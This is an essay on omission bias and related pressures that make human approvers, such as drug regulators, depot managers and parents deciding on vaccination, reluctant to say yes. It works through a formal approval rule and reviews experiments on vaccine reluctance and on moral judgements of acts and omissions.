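# Omission bias, anticipated regret and the reluctance of approvers to say yes

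## What an approver risks by saying yes or no

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer a harmful failure to act over an equally or less harmful act, or to judge it less harshly. Psychologists began to document it around 1990, in experiments on vaccination and moral judgement. Approvers, such as drug regulators, planning officers and engineers who sign off software changes, have the authority to let a proposed plan go ahead or to stop it. For most of them, saying yes starts something and saying no leaves things as they are, so a reluctance to cause harm by acting can become a reluctance to approve.

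In some proposals for advanced AI, known as open agency architectures, AI systems draft plans, other AI systems criticise them, and people decide whether a plan goes ahead. Drexler suggests the split between drafting and criticising, and davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* leaves the decision to human stakeholders. Simpler approval steps already exist. In many human-AI systems, another decision-maker, whose objective may differ, evaluates an action before it is carried out (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026, *From Proposal to Execution*).

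### Two ways to be wrong

A safety manager at a freight depot must decide whether to approve a new route for the forklift trucks. The route would avoid a crossing where the trucks sometimes hit people, but it would pass a loading bay where they will sometimes hit other people. She makes a mistaken approval if she accepts the route and it does more harm than it prevents, and a mistaken rejection if she turns it down when it would have prevented more harm than it caused.

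Writers on approval use the statistical labels "Type I" and "Type II" in opposite senses, so the labels are no help here. Type I means turning down a good project in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), an economic study of how organisations screen projects, and in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015), an article on drug approval. It means letting a bad drug through in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The two errors trade off. If a committee of fixed size requires more members to agree, it will let through fewer bad projects and turn down more good ones.

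Suppose the depot manager approves the new route, and a truck hits a packer at the loading bay. Anyone who asks why trucks were driving there will find a plan with her signature on it. Now suppose she refuses, and a truck hits a packer at the old crossing. That packer is just as badly hurt, but people had accidents at the crossing before, and nobody can prove that the new route would have prevented this one. The investigators will look into the driver, the brakes and the wet floor. Her refusal may be on file, but nothing about the accident gives them a reason to look for it.

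The FDA's critics make the same comparison with a sick boy in Michigan. If a new drug's side effects kill him, reporters interview his parents and the officials who approved the drug take the blame. If he dies because a drug that would have cured him is still under review, his parents and his doctor will probably never know. The page quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed recombinant human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but would not sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller became a prominent critic of the agency and the page campaigns against it, so the story is poor evidence of how common the motive is, though it is good evidence that the motive exists.

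In a cleaner but hypothetical test described by Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 91 state court judges imagined running a drug company and chose which of two agents for medical scans to sell. The old one had a well-established death rate of 1 in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was lower, 1 in 150,000, but scientists disagreed, and the true figure might lie anywhere from zero to 1 in 50,000. Of the judges, 57% chose the old drug, most often because they thought a drug with known properties carried less risk of liability. Some of this preference is dislike of uncertain odds, which the survey cannot separate from fear of a lawsuit. Either way, more patients would be expected to die with the old drug. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also point out that if the company never sells the new drug, nobody can find out whether selling it would have saved lives.

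Keeping a good drug off the market is a mistake that can last for years, because it produces none of the complaints and lawsuits that eventually get a bad drug withdrawn. Viscusi and Zeckhauser calculate what an approver gives up, using an example in which a patient chooses a treatment in each of two periods. One treatment works half the time. The other's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the best guess for it is also a half. A patient who starts with the uncertain treatment, stays with it if it works and switches if it fails can expect about 1.08 healthy periods, compared with exactly 1 for a patient who sticks with the known treatment. The gain depends on being able to switch, so the argument doesn't apply to irreversible plans.

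People harmed by a rejection can make themselves visible by organising. On October 11, 1988, AIDS activists held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs.

### Pressures that are easy to confuse

A commission causes an outcome through action, while an omission allows it through inaction. For example, switching off a patient's ventilator is a commission, and never connecting an identical patient to one is an omission. Baron and Ritov (1994) observe in *Reference points and omission bias* that many people who would not have started such treatment will still refuse to end it.

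Their example of omission bias is hurricane seeding, an attempt to weaken a storm by scattering chemicals into its clouds. Some people argued against seeding even if it would reduce the total harm, because the seeded storm would hurt different people, and whoever ordered the seeding would be responsible for that harm. The depot manager is in the same position with her two groups of packers.

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of things, whether or not keeping it takes action. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, describe a small West German town that had to move to make way for a strip mine. Planners offered scores of layouts, and the townspeople chose one extraordinarily like the old town, whose winding streets had grown up over centuries without a plan. Omission bias cannot explain this choice, because every option meant building a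 new town.

The default is whatever happens if the decision-maker does nothing, and it can differ from the status quo. For someone who has never registered as an organ donor, the status quo is not being a donor. But if a form enrols everyone who doesn't tick a box, the default is to become one. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020) note in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* that people tend to accept the default.

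Researchers took some time to separate omission bias from status quo bias, because in most choices doing nothing also keeps things as they are. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, separated them with stories in which things change unless somebody acts. Participants still preferred inaction, even though it brought change, and they showed no status quo bias when neither option was an omission. Maurice Schweitzer, however, did find a status quo bias between two options that both required action, so status quo bias is probably real but smaller than it first seemed.

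Anticipated regret is the regret that people making a choice expect to feel if it turns out badly. A driver might keep to the usual road home because he imagines how he would feel if he crashed on a scenic detour. In an experiment that Feldman and colleagues describe, most participants thought that a driver who had an accident on a route he didn't usually take would feel worse than one who had an accident on his regular route. The action effect is the related finding that people expect more regret over a bad outcome of acting than over the same outcome of not acting.

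People can feel regret in private, but blame comes from others, and blame avoidance means choosing so as to escape their criticism or punishment. An example from *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) is the manager who has already made a decision but hires consultants anyway, to have someone else to blame if it goes wrong. The paper surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration, asking how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had protected them at the organisation's expense. The average answer was 2.5, with 80% of managers admitting to at least one and 17% to five or more. The true figures are probably higher, because managers were reporting on themselves and the invitation to take part was passed down from boss to subordinate, so bosses who feared the answers could withhold it.

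Accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to others, makes blame possible, but it can also make a person think harder about the choice. It does not inherently push an approver toward yes or no.

An approver can also postpone the decision. *The psychology of doing nothing* (2003), a review of research on why people avoid decisions, calls this choice deferral and lists it separately from omission bias and status quo bias. The depot manager might ask for another six months of accident figures. Meanwhile the trucks would keep driving the old route, just as if she had refused.

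These pressures often push an approver towards no, but they are separate and can push in different directions. Ritov and Baron also used a story in which an investment manager will move a client's money into different shares unless the client objects. Participants attributed the most regret to the client who objected and then lost money. Like many approvers, this client consents by staying silent, so omission bias favours the plan. Fear of blame can also favour acting. Artinger and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of doctors reported practising defensively, for instance by ordering scans and prescribing antibiotics that their patients did not need. They also count as defensive the purchases of investors who, before the 2008 crash, bought assets they thought overvalued because everyone else was buying. An approver who fears blame looks for the choice that will be easiest to defend afterwards,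 which is often a refusal but may well be a yes where everyone else is saying yes.

### A rule for saying yes

A simple rule puts these pressures side by side. It is a deliberate simplification, meant for comparing cases, and nobody should read it as a law of behaviour. Let B be the expected harm that a plan prevents and H the expected harm that it causes, in the same units. An impartial approver says yes if

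B > H

A biased approver says yes only if

B > λH + k(qb − rc − e)

The rule comes from comparing the approver's loss from each answer. The loss from a yes is λH, the harm the plan causes multiplied by the weight the approver gives it, plus k × qb, where qb is the expected personal penalty for being found at fault. The loss from a no is B, the harm the plan would have prevented, plus k × (rc + e), where rc is the expected penalty if a mistaken rejection comes to light and e is the trouble of refusing. The approver says yes when the loss from a yes is smaller, and rearranging the terms gives the rule. For the depot, the unit is one working day lost to injury.

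| Symbol | Meaning | Depot example |
|---|---|---|
| B | expected harm the plan prevents | 13 |
| H | expected harm the plan causes | 10 |
| λ | caused-harm weight: units of prevented harm demanded for each unit caused | 1 |
| k | weight the approver gives to self-interest | 1 |
| q | chance that harm is traced to the approver | 0.05 |
| b | personal cost to the approver if it is | 100 |
| r | chance that a mistaken rejection comes to light | 0.01 |
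| c | personal cost to the approver if it does | 100 |
| e | trouble of rejecting | 0 |

The personal term is 0.05 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 − 0, which is 4. The plan must therefore prevent more than 14 days of injury, and it prevents 13. The manager turns it down, although it would have saved three days on balance. She has no omission bias, since λ is 1, and she gives a day of her own losses the same weight as a day of a packer's, since k is 1. She turns the plan down because the depot is five times as likely to penalise her for a yes as for a no.

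Small changes reverse the result. If r rises to 0.05, because someone now reviews refused plans as carefully as accidents, the personal term falls to zero and she decides as an impartial approver would. The AIDS protest affected the same term. If refusing takes effort, say e = 6, the personal term becomes −2, and she will approve plans that do slightly more harm than good. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar effect called "approval fatigue", in which people begin to click approve by reflex when software asks them for permission too often.

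Self-interest and λ also have different effects as plans get bigger. With q and b fixed, the personal term counts as four days against every plan, which is enough to stop a small improvement but trivial for a plan that would save 300 days (though a bigger accident would no doubt raise both q and b). The effect of λ grows with the harm a plan causes, and making refusals easier to trace would not reduce it. At λ = 2 and with no self-interest, the manager would want a plan that causes 10 days of injury to prevent more than 20, and one that causes 1,000 to prevent more than 2,000.

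The closest published forerunner of λ is a weight in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's model of a patient who considers a risky drug. A person who counts death from the drug as 1.5 times as bad as death from the disease will just accept a drug with a 15% chance of saving him and a 10% chance of killing him, because 1.5 × 10 is 15. Viscusi and Zeckhauser favour a weight of 1, which maximises the chance of survival. They mention the case of Zeckhauser's wife, who had advanced breast cancer and was offered a bone marrow transplant that would kill 4% of the patients who had it. The doctors disliked undertaking such procedures but, when pressed, guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Viscusi and Zeckhauser say this made the choice straightforward. If the 10 points are the gain before subtracting deaths from the treatment, as they assume, only somebody with a λ above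 2.5 (10 ÷ 4) would have refused. That is not far above the λ of about 2 that vaccination experiments imply for participants who show the bias.

A λ above 1 is a bias only by the standard of reducing total harm. For people who believe on reflection that causing harm is worse than allowing it, it is a moral view. The rule also assumes that B and H are the approver's own honest estimates. If the depot manager suspects that whoever drew up the new route exaggerated its benefits, lowers the estimate from 13 to 9 and refuses, she is not showing bias. An observer would see the same refusal as in the worked example. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to fix the harms of approving and refusing in advance and see what people choose.

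## Parents asked to vaccinate a child against a deadly flu

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked participants to imagine that their child faced a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A hypothetical vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some of the children who received it. Participants gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

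A parent who only wants the child to survive should accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000, since even at 9 the vaccinated child is slightly safer. Most participants set their limit well below 9. Among the reluctant participants, the average limit was about 5 in 10,000, half the flu's death rate, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

### How heavily people weigh a death from the vaccine

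The parent is the approver and the vaccine is the plan. Under the approval rule set out earlier, a plan that prevents harm B and causes harm H gets a yes when B is greater than λH plus a personal term. The personal term should be small here. Nobody audits the decision, although a parent may well imagine what the grandparents would say, and in a 1994 version the vaccine is free and comes with other vaccinations the child must have anyway. If we ignore the personal term, we can calculate λ from the highest vaccine risk a parent accepts. With B at 10, a parent whose limit is 5 has a λ of 2, because 10 = λ × 5, and a parent whose limit is 9 has a λ of about 1.1. A parent who accepts no risk has no finite λ, because no benefit would be large enough.

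The estimate of 2 therefore applies only to the reluctant participants, and only roughly. Whenever limits vary, the average λ is higher than the λ calculated from the average limit. For example, two parents with limits of 1 and 9 have an average limit of 5, which gives a λ of 2, but their own λs are 10 and 1.1, which average about 5.6.

For their 1994 paper, Baron and Ritov used a sign on a university walkway to recruit 41 people. They gave participants the flu story with four different death rates for the vaccine and asked how likely they would be to vaccinate at each rate. The table counts those who put the chance below 50%.

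| Vaccine deaths per 10,000 (the flu kills 10) | Participants who would probably not vaccinate | λ implied by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | above 10 |
| 5 | 34% | above 2 |
| 9 | 51% | above 1.1 |
| 13 | 76% | above 0.8 |

The median participant in this group had a λ of roughly 1.1, which is almost no bias. About a third had a λ above 2, and a fifth had one above 10. In the last row the vaccine is more dangerous than the flu, so an impartial parent would refuse it, yet five people (12%) said they would probably vaccinate. They may have been biased towards acting, or they may have misread the question. If they misread it, a few of the refusals in the top row are probably mistakes too.

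### Which deaths people refuse to cause

In one variation of the 1990 experiment, the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway, and reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply. Yet if the vaccine kills 5 in 10,000 and the flu kills 10, a child whose susceptibility nobody knows faces the same risk in both versions. The difference is that the vaccine in the original story kills some children who would otherwise have lived.

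Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, argue from this result that a dislike of acting cannot explain much of the reluctance. Vaccinating is an act in both stories and the numbers match, so people who preferred to do nothing would have refused equally often in both. They draw the same conclusion from a variation in the 1994 paper, in which the vaccine causes no deaths but sometimes fails, so a few vaccinated children still die of the flu. Participants were much more willing to give this vaccine than one that killed the same number of children.

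The difference matters for other kinds of plan. Suppose the depot manager could put up a barrier at the old crossing, which would prevent 3 days of injury and cause none, or open the new forklift route, which would prevent 13 and cause 10. Both save 3 days on balance, but if people treat forklifts as they treat vaccines, they will approve the barrier more often, because the new route would injure packers who would have been safe with the old one.

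Baron and Ritov explain much of the reluctance by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. A parent who takes not vaccinating as the starting point sees the vaccine as adding one kind of death, a loss, and removing another, a gain. If losses count double, the vaccine must prevent twice as many deaths as it causes, giving a λ of 2. When the same children die either way, the parent finds it harder to separate the deaths into two kinds and sees only fewer deaths. Loss aversion cannot explain why some participants would accept no vaccine risk, since gains would then have to count for nothing. A rule such as "do no harm", which ignores compensating benefits, fits those participants better.

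In another variation, Ritov and Baron told some participants that deaths from the vaccine would fall within a "risk group", and that no test could show whether a child belonged to it. Suppose, for illustration, that one child in a hundred is in the group and that the vaccine kills 5% of them. The overall rate is still 5 in 10,000, and without a test a parent has to treat that as their child's risk. Participants were nevertheless more reluctant to vaccinate. According to the study, they were not simply assuming the worst about their own child. Telling participants that deaths from the flu would fall within a risk group made no difference.

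Ritov and Baron's explanation is that people were applying a sensible habit where it could not help. It is usually prudent to find out whether a child is in danger before giving a drug, but here there was nothing to find out. An approver may also want an answer before agreeing when a proposal mentions an unresolved question about side effects, even if the overall estimate of harm already accounts for it. Someone drafting a proposal could therefore make refusal more likely by being candid about who might be vulnerable to the plan, but might gain nothing by being equally candid about who is vulnerable without it.

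### Doing nothing or keeping things as they are

An approver who says no usually both declines to act and keeps things as they are. In Ritov and Baron's 1992 study, participants preferred inaction even when it brought change, which suggests that they were drawn mainly to inaction rather than to the status quo. They also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that resulted from action, whether the action had changed the situation or preserved it.

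When both options led to something new, participants still preferred the one that required no action. Schweitzer (1994) found the same preference, so he disagrees with Ritov and Baron only about choices in which both options require an action.

Baron and Ritov's 1994 paper includes an experiment that is closer to a real approval step. The 89 participants imagined that they had high cholesterol and that their level would change in the coming year even if they kept taking the same medicine. In one version, they had to choose between staying on that medicine and switching to another. In the other, the pharmacy would keep supplying it unless they asked the doctor for a change. Participants rated how advisable each option was, and the researchers compared the ratings of options that led to the same cholesterol level.

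When participants had to choose, 30% favoured staying with the old medicine and 25% favoured switching, which was not a reliable difference. When the old medicine would arrive automatically, 44% gave the better ratings to doing nothing and 22% to acting. The results were the same when participants imagined being the patient's physician. The differences in average rating were small, at most 15 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but the two versions differed only in whether participants would get the old medicine by doing nothing.

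An organisation can choose between these versions when it designs its approval process. If plans lapse unless somebody signs them, refusing is an omission. If the form requires the approver to tick either "approve" or "reject", refusing takes as much action as approving, so some of the advantage of saying no should disappear, but not all. Approving would still cause the plan's side effects, and the flu experiments suggest that this troubles people more than having to act.

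### From the imaginary flu to whooping cough

In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) looked for the bias among people who had made a real choice. Some parents at the time feared that the vaccine against pertussis, or whooping cough, could kill or permanently damage a small number of children. The researchers mailed a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine. They asked respondents about their beliefs and their own children, and included questions designed to reveal omission bias.

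Of the 103 people who replied, 43 had not vaccinated their children against pertussis or would not do so. These respondents were more likely to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating, which by itself would explain their choice. But they were also more likely to show omission bias on the test questions, even after the researchers allowed for these beliefs (p = 0.004).

The sample is small and unrepresentative. Readers of a magazine that ran both sides of the argument had probably thought about vaccination more than most parents, and about four in ten of those who replied were refusers, so the survey cannot show how common the bias is. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a mother who has already turned down the vaccine has a reason to answer hypothetical questions in a way that fits that decision.

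Later work partly answers the second worry. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study in which DiBonaventura and Chapman asked adults to imagine a disease they had a 10% chance of catching and a vaccine that might cause the same disease. A substantial proportion refused the vaccine even when its risk was 9% or less, and participants who showed more of this bias were less likely to get a real flu vaccination that was free and convenient. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, report that answers to hypothetical vaccine questions have predicted real behaviour, both in studies that asked about past choices and in one that followed people over time.

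### The dispute over whether there is a bias at all

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, challenged most of these findings. They argued that the earlier experiments had measured the wrong thing, that it was unclear which choice counted as the omission, and that nobody had shown that a reluctance to vaccinate, even if it existed, was a bias.

They objected to the measure because naming a highest acceptable risk forces people to make "complex tradeoffs of utility and probability", which few people ever have to do. The answer scale is also a problem. In the standard version described by Jiménez and colleagues, participants consider vaccine risks from 0 to 10 in 10,000. An impartial person's limit is at the top of that range, so careless answers can only fall below it. A group of unbiased but inattentive people would therefore look reluctant on average.

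Connolly and Reb gave 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults a scenario in which the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, and a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. When the risks are equal, an impartial person has no reason to prefer either option, and someone with a λ even slightly above 1 should refuse. Taken at face value, the result puts most people's λ at 1 or below. But most adults have heard all their lives that they should vaccinate their children, and this probably influences their answers regardless of how they feel about acting in general. An approver looking at an unfamiliar plan has no such advice, so this result may not carry over to other approvals.

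Baron and Ritov had already run into a related difficulty in 1994. They varied how deadly the flu had been in the past year, while telling participants that the forecast for the coming year was accurate and always the same. Participants were less willing to vaccinate when the past year had been mild. In a follow-up with 29 people, 16 showed this pattern, and several explained that a mild year made them expect fewer deaths than the forecast predicted. Refusing for that reason is not evidence of a high λ, and researchers can't always tell from experiments of this kind why a participant refused.

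It isn't always clear what counts as an omission. In the 1994 story, the vaccine is given along with others that the child must have anyway, so a parent who refused it would presumably have to stop the nurse and say "not that one", which sounds like an act. In a later experiment on moral dilemmas that Baron and Goodwin report, participants agreed with the researchers about which option was the omission only 70% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from carelessness, but one participant objected that "Neither option is an omission!"

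Whether a choice is biased depends on what the person is trying to achieve. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, define a bias as a way of thinking that keeps people from reaching their own goals, and add that a person can have one without admitting it, even after reflection. The definition suits the flu story well, because a parent deciding about one child is not trading some people's lives against others', and accepting a 10 in 10,000 chance of death to avoid a 5 in 10,000 chance makes the child less likely to live. It suits the depot manager less well, because she would be moving injuries from one group of packers to another, and the second group could fairly ask why they should bear them.

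A parent might still reply that it would be worse to live with having caused the death than with the death alone. Such regret matters, and in Connolly and Reb's data, intentions depended less on a general preference for inaction than on the regret people expected to feel if vaccinating, or not vaccinating, turned out badly. Trying to avoid regret led some respondents to favour the vaccine and others to oppose it, and few mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices. But a parent who refuses for this reason exposes the child to an extra 5 in 10,000 risk of death to spare the parent's own feelings, which few parents would openly defend.

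### The reply and what followed

In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) responded with new experiments meant to avoid the faults in the earlier methods, and still found omission bias. They also tested whether a preference for whatever is normal could explain the bias, and found a small effect of that kind that could not account for it.

They also moderated their position, and now thought that the bias depended largely on whether a choice causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether it is an act or an omission. This fits the earlier variation in which the vaccine fails instead of killing. They reported large differences between individuals, with some people biased towards action, and argued that the bias would be worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority had it. This claim is more modest than the 1990 finding that most participants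 were reluctant, and the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

Later studies tried a simpler measure that Connolly and Reb had introduced, in which participants rate how severe a set of symptoms is when a disease causes them and when a vaccine does. In Connolly and Reb's study, 60% of participants rated the two as equally serious and only 8% rated the vaccine's side effects as worse. Brown and Kroll found the opposite tendency when they asked people to sort symptoms into mild, moderate and severe. For 9 of 13 symptoms, more people chose a milder category when the cause was a disease than when it was a vaccine.

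Jiménez and colleagues studied 202 women, half selected for favourable attitudes to vaccination and half for unfavourable ones. Each woman imagined that her one-year-old had fallen ill, either from a vaccine she had agreed to or from a disease she had declined to vaccinate against. She then rated 24 symptoms, such as vomiting and earache. The cause made no difference to the ratings or to how many symptoms the women remembered afterwards.

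This is a good reason to doubt that people see a vaccine's side effects as worse in themselves, but it is weaker evidence against omission bias in choosing. A father can think a fever is equally unpleasant whatever caused it and still refuse to give his daughter one, and that refusal is enough for a λ above 1.

Evidence on regret and responsibility also connects the two accounts. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995), participants tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the person deciding would learn the outcome of vaccinating or not vaccinating. *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, a study of parents, found that those with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, and linked this to how much moral blame they expected to feel for side effects. If people expect more regret and guilt over harm they cause, trying to avoid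 those feelings will usually look like omission bias, but if they expect more regret over doing nothing, it will look like the reverse.

A parent who refuses a vaccine will know if the child catches the disease, but a drug regulator or depot manager who turns something down will rarely learn whom it would have helped, and so is less likely to regret refusing.

### A bias in some of the people

The dispute seriously weakens the idea of a universal preference for inaction, but it does less damage to the claim that a sizeable minority of people demand much more benefit from a plan when the plan itself does some of the harm. The λ of 2 describes people who show the bias in one kind of hypothetical question, and it would be a mistake to use it for a typical approver.

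How much a minority matters depends on how an organisation combines its approvers' answers. Spranca and colleagues point out that even a rare bias could have large effects if the people who have it influence important decisions. In the 1994 figures, 34% of participants would probably have refused a vaccine that would halve the number of deaths. If an organisation picked three approvers at random from these participants, a plan like the vaccine would pass about 73% of the time by majority vote, and about 29% of the time if all three had to agree. This rough calculation assumes that the three decide without consulting each other, and that people would treat another plan as these participants treated a vaccine.

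## The tennis player who says nothing: judging harm by action and by omission

John West is the best player at his tennis club, and tomorrow he plays a tournament final against Ivan Lendl, a famous professional. At dinner John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. If Ivan eats the dressing, he will probably be up half the night with a stomach ache, and John will have a chance of winning. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, John is about to recommend it when Ivan orders it himself, so John says nothing.

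Spranca and colleagues gave both endings to 36 people. Of the 33 who thought John's intention was the same in each, 10 judged him more immoral for recommending the dressing, and nobody judged him more immoral for keeping quiet. The other 23 saw no difference.

People in the vaccine experiments said what they would do themselves, whereas people given the tennis story judge somebody else, as others do when they blame an approver. The depot manager may weigh injuries she causes and injuries she fails to prevent equally, but her employer and the packers' families will judge her by their own standards.

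### How much harsher the judgement is

In the first experiment by Spranca and colleagues, 37 of 57 students (65%) rated John's silence less bad than his recommendation. In that version he simply failed to warn Ivan, and nothing showed that he would have recommended the dressing if he had needed to. The researchers suggest this as one reason the figure fell to about 30% in the later experiment, though they had also changed how they asked the question. People looking back at a plan that an approver let lapse usually know as little about her reasons as those students knew about John's.

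In another of their stories, a mechanic called Sam sees a train start to roll towards some workmen and can switch it to a second track. Of 32 people, 21 ranked Sam lower for sending the train towards three men than for letting it roll towards three men, and nobody did the reverse. When the train was heading for only two men in the end, 10 people ranked Sam higher if he had switched it there and 9 ranked him lower. So acting brought extra blame when it made things worse, but didn't reliably bring extra credit when it made them better. An approver who expects to be judged this way risks more blame for a harmful yes than for a harmful no, and can't count on extra praise when a yes turns out well.

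All these people saw the endings side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans recruited online, each of whom read only one ending of each story. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They also used the original's second story, in which a witness to a car accident protects the guilty driver by either lying to the police or saying nothing.

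The table gives the difference between the two groups as Cohen's d, the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread of answers. Positive numbers mean higher ratings for the person who acted.

| Judgement | Tennis story | Witness story |
|---|---|---|
| Immorality | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Responsibility (compensation owed to the victim) | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Causation | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Intent | 0.28 | 0.58 |

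If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.45 means there is about a 62% chance that someone who read that John recommended the dressing would give a harsher rating than someone who read that he kept quiet. Only the causation result in the witness story is too uncertain to rule out an effect of zero. Participants also thought the person who did nothing would feel slightly more regret, the reverse of the usual action effect.

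Jamison and colleagues put the original immorality effects at 1.21 and 1.46, roughly three times as large as their own. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the original study measured differences within each person's answers. The smaller figures are probably the better guide for approvers, since an investigator normally has one accident and one decision to judge, with no matching case for comparison. Participants did not excuse silence, though, and in the endings where John won the match, they rated his immorality at an average of about 78 out of 100 when he had recommended the dressing and 64 when he had said nothing.

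Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*. The overall effect was g = 0.45, on nearly the same scale as d, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests suggested publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones, but the effect survived most corrections.

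The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. An earlier poster on the same project, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, gave a preliminary figure of 0.80 and reported that results varied enormously from study to study. Its inclusion rules left out trolley dilemmas and any case where acting and not acting affect different people. The depot plan is such a case, so the pooled figure may be a poor guide to how people would judge the manager.

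Tahamata and Tseng (2025) found the same leniency towards omissions in stories that other researchers had written to study intent and outcome. Selective publication is less of a concern for this result because earlier studies using those stories had never reported a difference between acting and not acting.

### Judging somebody else and deciding for oneself

A person can judge harmful acts more harshly and still choose the less harmful option when the decision is theirs. Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to rate treating and not treating an infection that had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. Treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. The researchers balanced such cases with others in which the two risks were swapped, and on average people rated acting 16 points lower than doing nothing on a scale from −100 to 100. But when treatment was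 safer, only 13% of the comparisons favoured leaving the infection alone. One person who preferred to leave it alone admitted that treatment was slightly less risky, "but the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

In the approval rule, λ describes how the approver herself weighs harm, and the personal term describes what other people will do to her. If the asymmetry is weaker in decisions than in blame, as the meta-analysis found, her own λ may be close to 1 while the people who judge her still treat a harmful yes as worse than a harmful no. Teaching her to weigh harms evenly would then achieve little, because she would still be right to expect more blame for a harmful yes.

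DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, argue that researchers should explain judging and deciding separately. Anticipated regret could make people avoid acting, but it probably doesn't explain why they judge a stranger's act more harshly than an omission. Doubt about a stranger's intentions could explain lenient judgements of omissions, but it can't explain people's own choices, since they know what they intend. They propose that the asymmetry in judgement causes much of the asymmetry in choice, because people learn that others punish omissions less and choose accordingly.

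They tested this with a game in which one player, the owner, had a dollar and another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. A taker who let the time run out got 85 cents and the owner got nothing, which was worse for both of them than taking 90 cents. In half of the games, a third player could then fine the taker up to 30 cents. The share of takers who let the time run out was 28% when no fine was possible and 51% when one was. In a second experiment, which also let the taker split the dollar evenly, the figures were 21% and 49%.

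The third players fined takers an average of 14.4 cents for running out the clock and 20.8 cents for taking 90. After the fine, takers kept slightly more by running out the clock (70.6 cents) than by taking 90 (69.2 cents). They probably hadn't worked this out, though. When the researchers asked all the players to guess the fines, the average guess was only 2 cents lower for running out the clock, which would not have covered the 5 cents it cost. Some takers may have wanted to avoid disapproval itself, and some of the 28% may just have been slow.

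DeScioli and colleagues also ran a version in which takers could reach the wasteful outcome (85 cents and nothing) only by selecting it. Few did, and the third players fined that choice more heavily than taking 90 cents. An approver who lets a proposal expire in her inbox may therefore be punished less than one who rejects it in writing, though the proposal fails either way.

The third players fined the omission about 69% as much as the act, which allows a rough calculation for the depot. Suppose the depot traces harm from refusals as often as harm from approvals (q and r are both 0.05), but penalises a refusal 69 instead of 100. The personal term is then 0.05 × 100 − 0.05 × 69, or about 1.6 days, and the new route passes because it saves 3 days on balance. If the depot rarely traces refusals (r = 0.01), the term is about 4.3 and the route fails. On these numbers, the manager is reluctant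 mostly because the depot rarely traces refusals, and much less because acts are condemned more than omissions. Fines of a few cents in an online game are a shaky basis for estimating workplace penalties, but the order of importance would stay the same even if the estimates were quite far off.

### Why people condemn the act more

Many people think John causes the stomach ache only if he speaks. Of 26 students who judged his silence less bad and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said he played a greater part in the outcome when he recommended the dressing and that this justified their judgement. One wrote that in the silent ending John "doesn't plant the seed". Spranca and colleagues found that people were especially lenient when the harm would have happened without the person there. In one of their stories, a soldier avoids a mission by making sure a radio message doesn't get through.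 About half the participants judged him less harshly if he stepped away from an antenna that worked only when he stood beside it than if he turned the antenna the wrong way. Both are acts, but in the first case the message would also have been lost if he had never been there.

Almost anyone who refuses a plan can use this excuse. Packers would have been hurt at the old crossing even if the depot had never hired the manager. But deciding about routes is her job, so we learn little about how well she did it by comparing what happened with what would have happened without her.

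Differences in perceived intent explain part of the asymmetry too. Participants in the replication thought that the witness who lied meant more harm than the one who kept quiet (d = 0.58). But 10 of the 33 people who saw equal intentions in the tennis story still judged the recommendation worse, so intent can't be the whole explanation. Intent is also less relevant to approvers, because a manager who signs a plan with side effects usually wants none of them, whereas John wants Ivan to be ill. Most of the evidence about blame comes from stories in which someone intends harm.

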